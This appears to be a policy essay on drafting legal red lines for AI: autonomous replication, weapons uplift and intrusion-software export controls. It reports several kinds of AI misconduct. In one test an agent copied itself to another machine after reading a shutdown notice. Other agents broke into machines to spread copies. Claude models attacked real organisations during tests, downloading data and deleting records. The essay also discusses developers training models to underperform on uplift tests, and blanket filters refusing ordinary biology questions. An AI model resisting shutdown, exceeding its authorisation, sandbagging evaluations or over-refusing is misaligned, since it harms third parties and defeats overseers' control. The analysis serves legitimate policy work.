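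Models' success rates on AISI's replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the tasks are simplified, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's view that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". Models still had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. The Fudan team had supplied this access and did not test whether a copy could keep it.

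A high average on separate tasks is also weak evidence that a model can complete the whole job. Suppose an attempt needs one success in each of four areas, and a model has an independent 60% chance in each. It would complete the attempt only 13% of the time. A model that can retry failed steps will do better, but one with a serious weakness in a single area may never finish. A legal threshold based on the average score could therefore ban a model that always fails at an essential step.

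### Copies on machines the system has to break into

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade published a test that combined the steps. An agent had to break into another machine on a test network, install a model and its agent program there, and get the copy to respond. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of runs, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19%.

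In one demonstration, the smaller model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. Each copy attacked the next target, and no human intervened after the first instruction. The researchers had given every target one easily exploited weakness and no further defences, so the rates would presumably be much lower against a well-protected company.

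Claude Opus 4.6 did better still, succeeding in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. But Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen3.5, because it had no access to its own weights. Qwen3.5 is a different and probably weaker model, so this may not count as replication even under the broad Beijing wording. A drafter would surely want to cover an AI system that breaks into computers and leaves working agents behind, whichever model those agents run on.

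Some agents also downloaded the Qwen model from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine. A definition that requires a system to transfer its own files would not cover these runs, although they ended with the same model running in the same place, so it is safer to define replication by its result.

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36, which gives the published rate of 33%. If refusals counted as failures, the rate would be 15%. The 33% rate suits a ban on a capability, since people can often get around refusals or train them away, while the 15% rate suits a ban on behaviour.

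### Why only one group announced a crossed line

| Test | What counted as success | Access to the destination | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 (Pan and colleagues) | A separate running copy on the same machine | Already available | 9 of 10 trials |
| Fudan, 2025 (Pan and colleagues) | A running copy in a separate container that answers a greeting | Credentials supplied | 7 of 10 trials |
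| RepliBench, 2025 | A single step, done at least once in ten attempts | Tested separately | Above 50% on 15 of 20 task families (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Palisade, 2026, same model (Air and colleagues) | A copy on another machine that responds | Agent has to break in | 33% of runs without a refusal |
| Palisade, 2026, different model (Air and colleagues) | A working Qwen model on another machine | Agent has to break in | 81% of runs without a refusal |

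In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because they read the 2025 Fudan study as evidence for the ability and RepliBench as evidence against it. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. A model could copy itself onto a machine that researchers provide and still be unable to get one on its own. Uuk and colleagues also note that neither study shows sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles.

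The Fudan announcement also assumes that the red line concerns ability. The agents copied themselves because a researcher told them to, so they didn't break a rule against copying without approval. The researchers' conclusion is still reasonable for a capability ban, because a system that can copy itself with approval can generally do so without it.

If a law bans systems "capable of" replicating without authorization, the condition about authorization makes no difference unless something outside the system, such as a password that only a person holds, prevents unapproved copying. A court could ignore the condition, in which case the ban would cover any competent agent built on an open-weight model. Or it could read the condition as requiring such a safeguard, in which case a model's legality would depend on whether the computer running it has one.

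### Copying that nobody wants to ban

A replication ban could easily cover everyday computing tasks such as backups. If an AI agent runs a company's nightly backup and its own weights are among the files, it makes an exact copy of itself without human assistance, which breaches the Beijing wording. The Fudan definition excludes backups because the copy isn't running, but for the same reason it excludes a system secretly storing its weights on an outsider's server, where anyone could start them later. To separate the two cases, a definition has to depend on where the copy is and who controls it.

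Automatic scaling of cloud services is harder to judge. A language model is copying itself if it manages the servers, but not if ordinary software starts the extra copies. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they had access to a server cluster and came under operational pressure. But operators want a scaling system to add copies under pressure, up to a limit.

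People usually approve that limit in advance rather than each copy. If "explicit approval" meant a decision on every copy, someone would have to be available at all hours to approve the copies that keep a busy website running. If a general policy is enough, it might also cover copies that nobody foresaw, unless it limits their number and location.

A programmer might also ask a coding agent to set up a second agent to check its work. The second agent usually sends its requests to the same model on the same servers, so no weights are copied. The Fudan definition excludes this case because the new agent would stop working if those servers shut down. The Beijing wording probably includes it as the creation of a new system of similar ability, which would be prohibited unless the programmer "assisted" as well as approved.

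A person who downloads an open-weight model also makes a copy, but no AI system is acting, so none of the wordings applies. If the person then asks an agent running on that model to install it on a second laptop, the request closely resembles the instruction in the first Fudan experiment, and most people would call it installing software. One more copy of a popular open-weight model hardly affects whether anyone could delete them all. It matters much more whether the new copy is running outside anyone's control.

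### Whose approval counts

The texts that allow replication with approval either require it from a "human" or do not specify who must approve. A criminal who orders an open-weight agent to spread across other people's computers has given explicit human approval, so the usual red line does not prohibit the spread. Air and colleagues treat such deliberate release as one of the two threats that their results bear on. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which covers the self-improvement half of the Beijing red line, finds that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear".

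The consent of at least two people seems relevant, whoever is responsible for the AI system and whoever owns the computer receiving the copy. Hacking laws already protect the computer's owner. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids certain access to computers "without authorization". A replication law would add most where the owner has no complaint, for example when an agent pays for a server in the normal way but its developer never wanted a copy there.

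In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the American hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. If a court read a replication statute the same way, an agent with permission to create servers might be free to put copies of itself on them.

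### An approved task and an unapproved act

The 2025 Fudan study includes an example of such stretching. The researchers had asked an agent to keep its system operating and preserve running processes during an upgrade. After reading a notice that the system would be permanently shut down and replaced, the agent copied itself to another machine. Pan and colleagues correctly describe this as copying without explicit instruction, but a lawyer could reply that the researchers had asked for continued operation and got it. Pan and colleagues describe only one such case, so we can't tell how often this would happen.

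In 2026 several AI systems went beyond their approved tasks on the real internet, by hacking rather than by copying themselves. In July OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs, according to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026). In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

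The tests therefore authorised an attack, but not on anyone real. Anthropic acknowledged in September that none of the instructions specified which systems the model could attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. The model then downloaded user data and deleted records. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

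This is an easy case under a rule that requires explicit approval, since nobody had approved an attack on that company. It is harder under a rule against exceeding instructions, because the instructions didn't limit where the model could look.

AISI's own incident is a harder case. AISI reported that in late July, AI agents in one of its security evaluations took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted, had not explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing there. Arguably, AISI had approved internet use and left the details to the agents.

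The word "explicit" helps because it means that silence is not approval. Requiring explicit approval for all internet use is a burden, since an agent may take thousands of actions and nobody can list them all beforehand. The requirement would be much less of a burden for replication, because most people never need an agent to copy its own weights, and those who do could name the permitted machines.

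It would also be a mistake to excuse a system because it believed it had approval. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

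If a developer with full access to a model can't settle what the model believed, a court probably can't either. A court could more practically ask whether a responsible person had in fact approved the act, and consider knowledge and recklessness only for the people who ran the system. It would then look at why Anthropic thought the test network was closed, and at why AISI gave its agents internet access without telling them what was off limits.

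## Weapons uplift: how much help, compared with what

The usual worry about AI and weapons is that a system will help a person, rather than act on its own as a self-copying system does. A law against this needs a measure of that help, commonly called "uplift". According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), uplift usually means a change in what people can do that is attributable to AI access. To find it, testers compare how often people succeed at a task with the AI system and how often similar people succeed with the other help available to them, which is the baseline.

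Evaluators can measure uplift by subtracting the baseline success rate from the success rate with AI help, or by dividing the rate with AI help by the baseline rate. Both results depend on who is being tested, what they are trying to do and what the baseline includes. Most laws and company policies leave at least one of these unspecified.

### One model, different verdicts

Suppose testers give a demanding laboratory task to beginners, biology graduates and specialists. Some of them work with a search engine and textbooks, some also have last year's best free AI model, and some have a new model that a regulator is thinking of banning. The success rates below are invented.

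| User | Search engine and textbooks | Last year's free model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Biology graduate | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Specialist | 80% | 84% | 88% |

Compared with the search engine, the new model raises beginners' success rate from 1% to 4% and graduates' from 20% to 45%. A law against models that at least triple the success rate would ban the new model if the regulator tested beginners, but allow it if the regulator tested graduates. A law against models that add at least 20 percentage points would do the opposite. If the regulator compared the new model with last year's free model instead, both laws would allow it for either group.

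Neither formula is always better. The difference gives the number of extra successes per hundred attempts, while the ratio shows large relative changes in rare events. The danger also depends on how many people try. With the new model instead of the search engine, a thousand beginners would produce 30 extra successes and twenty graduates would produce five.

The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. If a regulator compares each model with the one before it, every model may pass while the total help keeps growing. If ten successive models each raised a low success rate by 30%, together they would raise it almost fourteenfold. A fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2021, prevents this. But eventually even models that are mediocre for their time will fail against a fixed baseline, and banning one achieves little if anyone can download a better one.

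A baseline without AI is also getting harder to observe. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect AI to become part of attackers' work in ways that nobody records, which will make it difficult to find out how attackers perform without it. Researchers may then have to recruit people and bar them from using AI. Even that takes some effort now that ordinary search engines show AI-written answers.

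### How the laws describe help

*California SB 53* (2025) has the most developed wording in force. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

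The statute requires both the 50 casualties and the expert-level assistance. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* wrongly lists them as separate alternatives, as if help with any such weapon were enough by itself.

"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help and involves no comparison. A professional chemist could receive expert-level answers and be no better off. The Act also doesn't specify whether the expert is a new PhD or one of the best in the world, or how skilled the person receiving the help must be.

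Under an exception in SB 53, the risk from information that a model gives out does not count if the information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't defend its model by pointing to a competitor's foundation model that gives the same answers. The baseline for comparison is roughly the internet without general-purpose AI, and it doesn't rise when someone releases a new foundation model.

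The exception compares a model's information with what is already public, while uplift compares users' success with and without the model. The exception fits a model that recites a textbook, but not one that suggests why a user's experiment failed after looking at a photograph of it. Nobody could have published that advice beforehand, even if every fact in it is in a textbook. A model that combines facts from forty papers into one answer is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the papers are "substantially similar" to a summary of them.

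California's earlier attempt, SB 1047, was much closer to a ban. It would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm, which included using one of these weapons to cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the less strict version. SB 1047 also had an exception for public information, but its baseline was anything an ordinary person could reasonably find outside the covered models. Only the largest models were covered, so answers from smaller ones apparently counted as public information, and the baseline would have risen with each new small model.

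New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier models, originally set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. It also used a narrower causal test. If another person used the model to do harm, that conduct had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The amended act largely adopts California's definition, so it has the same gaps.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes the risk of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or of significantly increasing the impact they can have. This wording covers skilled attackers as well as beginners, because a model can make an expert's attack more harmful without making it easier to start. The code doesn't define "significantly" or set a baseline for measuring either change.

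The newest text is a draft federal bill that Anthropic presented to US lawmakers, as Politico reported in October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government ask a judge to halt a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm above California's two limits. The harm would have to result from a cyberattack by the model, its escape from the developer's control, or a biological weapon that it made or released.

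"Imminent" is a poor fit for uplift. If a model raised the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack from 1% to 2%, that would be terrible, but no particular attack would be imminent on any given day. As reported, the draft also refers to a model creating the weapon, which may not include a model that coaches a person through the work. If the bill uses the same words as the press account, it could miss the most commonly feared case.

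| Text | Words describing the help or risk | Size of harm | Main elements left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "expert-level assistance"; "materially contribute" | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The user, the kind of expert, the model's causal share |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as California's | Same as California | Same as California |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "cause or materially enable" | "Mass casualties" from weapons | The number of casualties, the causal share |
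| EU code of practice | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | No number for this risk | The baseline, the size of the change |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | "foreseeable, imminent risk" | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Whether helping a person counts, how likely the harm must be |

The harm limits are the most exact part of these texts, but they specify how large the disaster must be, not how much the model must help. A model could add a great deal to a small attack or almost nothing to a huge one. The limits also don't include a probability. Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so excluding the remote cases depends on the word "material", which the laws don't define.

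This vagueness is tolerable in California's SB 53, which isn't a ban, because a developer unsure whether a risk is "material" can include it in its safety plan. Under a criminal ban, the same developer would have to decide whether releasing the model would be a crime.

### How the companies word their thresholds

AI companies have written weapons thresholds that generally trigger extra safeguards instead of stopping a model. These thresholds define who receives the help more specifically than the laws do.

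| Threshold | Who receives the help | Baseline | Size of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | Can "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (2026) | A well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a scarce world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, "High" (2025) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance that lets them create a known threat |
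| Google DeepMind, first level (2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

The footnotes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are a useful model for drafters because they put rough numbers on vague words. A "small number" of world-leading specialists, for example, means something like hundreds. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The weapons must be able to cause consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which is a far higher threshold than California's 50 people. Anthropic notes that its use of "catastrophic risk" doesn't follow any statute.

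These thresholds have changed often. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and set no minimum harm. The current one covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI's 2023 framework also covered all four kinds, while its 2025 threshold covers biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind began in 2024 with separate biology thresholds for amateurs and experts, and later replaced them with a single threshold based on the attacker's resources.

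The hardest change to evaluate is in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. According to its version history, Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs". Before a revision in May 2026, the threshold was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the new version requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic considers this a clarification. Anthropic (2026) calls the revision a way to "better track the threat model of concern".

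A lawyer would probably call the new wording a change of substance, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing the best specialist in the field. In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. The old wording might well have covered such a model, but Anthropic found it much less clear whether the model met the new threshold.

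The revision may be justified, since a threshold that every strong model crosses no longer separates dangerous models from the rest. But, as with replication, a legislature that copied a company's threshold would have to decide whether to follow such revisions. Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A company can manage that uncertainty by adding safeguards early, as Anthropic does for known weapons, but a criminal court can't convict someone because a model might have crossed the threshold.

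### Trials of beginners with and without AI

The best evidence on uplift comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI. With enough participants, a large difference in success between the two groups is probably due to the AI. By early 2025, AI models had done very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but nobody knew how much such models would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

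Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

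Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference was not significant, and neither was the difference on any single task, though people with AI did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

Because so few people finished, the team later pooled the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI would make success on a typical task like these about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have somewhat reduced people's chance of success, or more than doubled it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

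A computer-based trial from the same period had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices written questions and programming problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four sets of questions, and on three of them the novices with AI also beat experts who had no AI, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

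The two results are compatible because answering biology questions is a different task from doing lab work. AI models can supply a great deal of knowledge, but they can't do the physical work. A law about "assistance" would have to specify which task counts, since the same generation of models gave large uplift on the first and little or none on the second.

The results of both trials also depended on how well people used the AI. In the computer-based trial, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were helping. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. That is plausible. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit in the cell task, the only task with enough successes to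 check, but nearly all their participants were novices, so their trial wasn't a strong test of the idea.

### What the companies have tested

In 2025, Anthropic ran an early company trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the internet-only group 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI companies, listed no such trial at the other six.

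*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much larger trial at Amazon, which recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans for fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some never used it, and some used it only to revise a plan they had written without it. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

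The trial is especially relevant to drafters because the team turned "material uplift" into a rule before collecting the results. They specified a minimum and maximum level of education for most participants, a baseline (public tools such as internet search) and a minimum attack size of 100 casualties. To meet the rule, the model had to improve some measure of the plans by a statistically significant amount that was at least 10% of the measure's scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan.

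Only the radiological plans passed, but reviewers rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level for every kind of weapon, from 19% of the biological cases to 69% of the chemical ones. So a test for "expert-level assistance", the phrase in SB 53, can produce a different result from a test for uplift. Neither Anthropic's current thresholds nor OpenAI's 2025 threshold covers radiological weapons, the only kind for which the plans passed.

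After Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters, the model no longer exceeded the limits. That might satisfy a ban on behaviour, but the model could still fail a capability test run with its safeguards removed.

Anthropic's more recent tests rely heavily on experts' ratings. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, no participant in a spring 2026 trial with Claude Mythos Preview produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and credible enough to carry out. In September, Anthropic reported that experts had rated Claude Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

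In another exercise with that model, teams of AI experts and biologists from outside the relevant specialty did nearly as well as teams that included specialists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so nobody measured how they would have done without it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the novel-weapons threshold. It acknowledged that it is hard to be fully confident either way about the threshold for known weapons, and treated the model as having crossed it.

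### Whether a trial could prove a legal element

If a company's own trial shows a large effect, the company can hardly argue later that it could not have foreseen the risk. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason not to run trials unless the law requires them.

It is much harder to prove how much a model contributed. American courts have had a similar problem with drugs and chemicals, where a study may show that a product makes an illness more common without showing what made a particular person ill. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1995), a federal appeals court required evidence that a drug had more than doubled the risk of a birth defect, because if a drug exactly doubles a risk, half of the cases among its users would have occurred anyway. The drug is more likely than not to have caused a given case only if it more than doubles the risk.

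The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models does not meet this standard. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, about 30% of the successes with AI are due to the AI. A rough calculation from the published range gives about a one in eight chance that AI at least doubles success on a typical task. "Materially contribute" probably requires less than doubling, but the statute gives no figure, so a court would have to decide whether 1.4 times was enough.

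The same trial didn't rule out the possibility that the models doubled success, because its upper estimate was 2.62. A developer legally required to rule out a doubling would therefore fail, but a prosecutor required to prove one would fail too, so the result would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

More participants would help, but the number needed grows quickly when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group. The laboratory trial had fewer than 80 in each and took 39 four-hour sessions. By the time the larger trial was finished, the models it tested would be out of date.

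The trials also don't measure what the laws require. The participants grew cells, answered questions or wrote plans, while SB 53 is about a risk of more than 50 casualties. Connecting the two would take expert judgment about how better performance on these tasks changes the chance of an attack. An uplift trial could be a reasonable basis for deciding whether a model needs safeguards or further tests. It would be weak proof of a crime unless the legislature made the trial result itself the element to be proved, for instance by banning models that exceed a stated score in a prescribed test.

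### Putting a number on "meaningful"

Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger but can't be enforced consistently without a number. There have been a few attempts to set one. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that an uplift of five times or more in its acquisition trial would indicate significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4's result was about 2.5 times, below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger and applied stronger safeguards. Amazon's rule uses 10% of a scale.

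Neither number comes from evidence about attacks. Anthropic called its estimate simplistic, and nobody can show that the danger begins when a plan's grade improves by 10%. A legislature could still choose such a number if it accepts that the choice is partly arbitrary.

The usual objection to publishing a numerical threshold is that companies will tune their models to it. Participants in the workshop worried about this. A developer could train a model to do badly on the known tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. It could also recruit trial participants who use AI poorly, or make the trial so small that almost no difference is statistically significant. Amazon's rule would be vulnerable to small trials if it became law, because it counts uplift only when the difference is significant.

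This argument is strong against publishing the test but much weaker against publishing the number. A law can state that a model must not double the success of people with a science degree, while an independent tester keeps the tasks secret and chooses the participants. The law can also discourage small trials, which produce wide ranges of uncertainty, by requiring the developer to show that even the upper estimate is below the limit. If the law gives no number, a company can still tune its tests, and it can also dispute what "meaningful" means.

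### The same answer in a vaccine laboratory

A precise number still wouldn't separate harmful help from useful help. Vaccine researchers also use the methods in the laboratory trial, such as growing cells and producing viruses. If a model doubles a beginner's success at this work, it does so for a student in a vaccine laboratory as well as for a terrorist. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise notes that "uplift" applies to beneficial gains as much as to dangerous ones.

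Anthropic asked biologists to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease, to find out whether generalists with AI could match leading specialists in work relevant to weapons. The exercise was a sensible test because defending against a pathogen requires much of the same knowledge as designing one. That overlap also means a high score can't show whether a model will be used for defense or for weapons design.

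Drafters can reduce the overlap between peaceful and hostile uses by choosing narrower tasks. Planning how to release a weapon in a crowd has few peaceful uses, so banning help with it would hinder medicine little. But production is often the harder part for an attacker, and it is also where peaceful and hostile work are most alike. A ban limited to clearly hostile tasks would therefore miss much of the help that matters, but extending it to all help with production would cover a good microbiology tutor.

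Filters on a model's answers have the same difficulty. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions because skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. This was safe, but it shut out many people with innocent questions. Anthropic's policy also allows trusted users to be exempted from some filters, so a vaccine laboratory might get an answer that an anonymous customer would not.

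A rule about access can make that distinction because it depends on the user as well as the model. A pure capability ban applies to the model itself, which still has the ability behind its filters. The ban would therefore take that ability away from the vaccine laboratory too, unless the law made an exception for permitted purposes.

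## Hacking ability: what export controls on intrusion software got wrong and repaired

Export-control officials faced a similar problem with hacking tools, which security teams need as much as attackers do. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that agree on common lists of weapons and sensitive goods, adopted the term "intrusion software". According to Learn Export Compliance, France and Britain proposed the change after campaigners complained that repressive governments were using such software to spy on dissidents and reporters. Each member state applies the lists through its own law, usually by requiring a licence to export. A licence requirement is much milder than a ban, but the definition still has to separate attackers' tools from defenders', and the 2013 wording did this badly.

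### What the 2013 wording covered

Intrusion software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools (such as antivirus programs) or to defeat a device's protections against unsafe code. It also had to extract or alter data, or change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it ran instructions from outside. Notes to the definition excluded debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices. Most spyware meets the definition, as do many exploits (pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in a program).

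However, as Just Security explained, the states controlled systems and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, rather than intrusion software itself. They also controlled "technology", meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software. If a company sold a police force a console that infected phones and collected their messages, the console needed a licence but the code it planted on the phones did not.

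Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) give the apparent reason for this indirect approach in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense at Risk*. A control on malicious code would have hindered researchers who send each other samples to study. It might also have required a traveller with an infected phone to get a licence.

Access Now, a digital-rights group, thought the new controls covered only products whose only purpose was surveillance. Many security researchers disagreed, and the first American attempt to apply the controls gave them good evidence.

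### The American draft of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft rule from the US export regulator, would have required a licence to export the items it covered to any destination except Canada. The regulator acknowledged that the wording covered penetration-testing products, which security teams use to attack a network, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The wording also covered unpublished research on how to exploit flaws. The regulator would normally have refused licences for products that could use "zero-day" exploits, which target flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

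The draft made it harder to report bugs responsibly. Suppose an American researcher found a flaw in a German company's product and wanted to explain to the company how to exploit it. The exploit code could be exported without a licence, but the explanation could count as controlled technology. Publishing the explanation for everyone, including criminals, would have required no licence, because American export rules don't apply to published information. The draft therefore put more restrictions on telling the company privately than on telling the public. Sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export, so two engineers in the same office might have needed a licence to discuss an unpublished exploit.

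The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments and later summarised the main objections in *Information Security Controls* (2021). Commenters thought that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that they placed a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and that the control on development technology could cripple research.

The charge of inaccuracy was mostly about the phrase "standard execution path". Bratus and colleagues gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a running program and changes what it does next. Engineers use it to repair, monitor and debug software. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, added that nothing in a program's code shows which path is standard. That depends on what the programmers meant the program to do, and they may be unsure. The definition therefore depended on the intentions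 of whoever made the software under attack, although the states had wanted a technical description that didn't depend on anybody's intentions.

This criticism of the phrase is convincing, though some of the examples seem overstated, because the definition also required intrusion software to be designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections, which ordinary repair tools aren't. Bratus replied that this condition excludes little of practical value, since exploits that can't get past modern protections are obsolete. Defenders also sometimes have to defeat protections, for instance when ransomware uses them to prevent its removal.

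Bratus and colleagues proposed to control "exfiltration software" instead, which sends data out of a computer without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user. This would have fitted the original concern about surveillance much better, and permission is easier to establish than a program's standard path. But this definition would not cover a tool that wipes a hospital's computers without copying anything, so it would be too narrow for a law about cyberattacks in general.

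### Exempting activities instead of redefining the software

The United States abandoned the draft and renegotiated with the Wassenaar group in 2016 and 2017. The revised text narrowed "operation" of and "communication with" intrusion software to "command and control" and excluded programs limited to delivering updates that the system's owner or administrator has permitted. The change to "command and control" already appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides on revisions up to 2016.

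The most important change exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

The states had not found a better technical description of intrusion software, so they kept the disputed definition and exempted certain activities from the control. A bug report and a lesson in attacking the same bug can contain identical information and differ only in recipient and purpose.

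The American rule of October 2021 went further by allowing exports of the controlled tools to most destinations without a licence, though it restricts sales to many foreign governments. An exporter also loses this exemption if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on an information system without the system owner's authorization. The regulator expected about 170 extra licence applications a year, 50 of them for the newly created categories, and estimated the paperwork would cost $2,520. These rough figures suggest that the exemptions removed nearly all of the burden that had alarmed the industry.

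The exemptions also have difficult boundaries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), two researchers who share exploit techniques for general study are not doing vulnerability disclosure, because neither is responsible for fixing anything. They may still be exempt if they intend to publish. A company may train a foreign partner's security staff without a licence, but in some countries it needs one if government officials also attend. The regulator's test for training includes who the trainees are and what they will do with the material, which a programmer can't determine by looking at the software.

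### Tools designed mainly for crime

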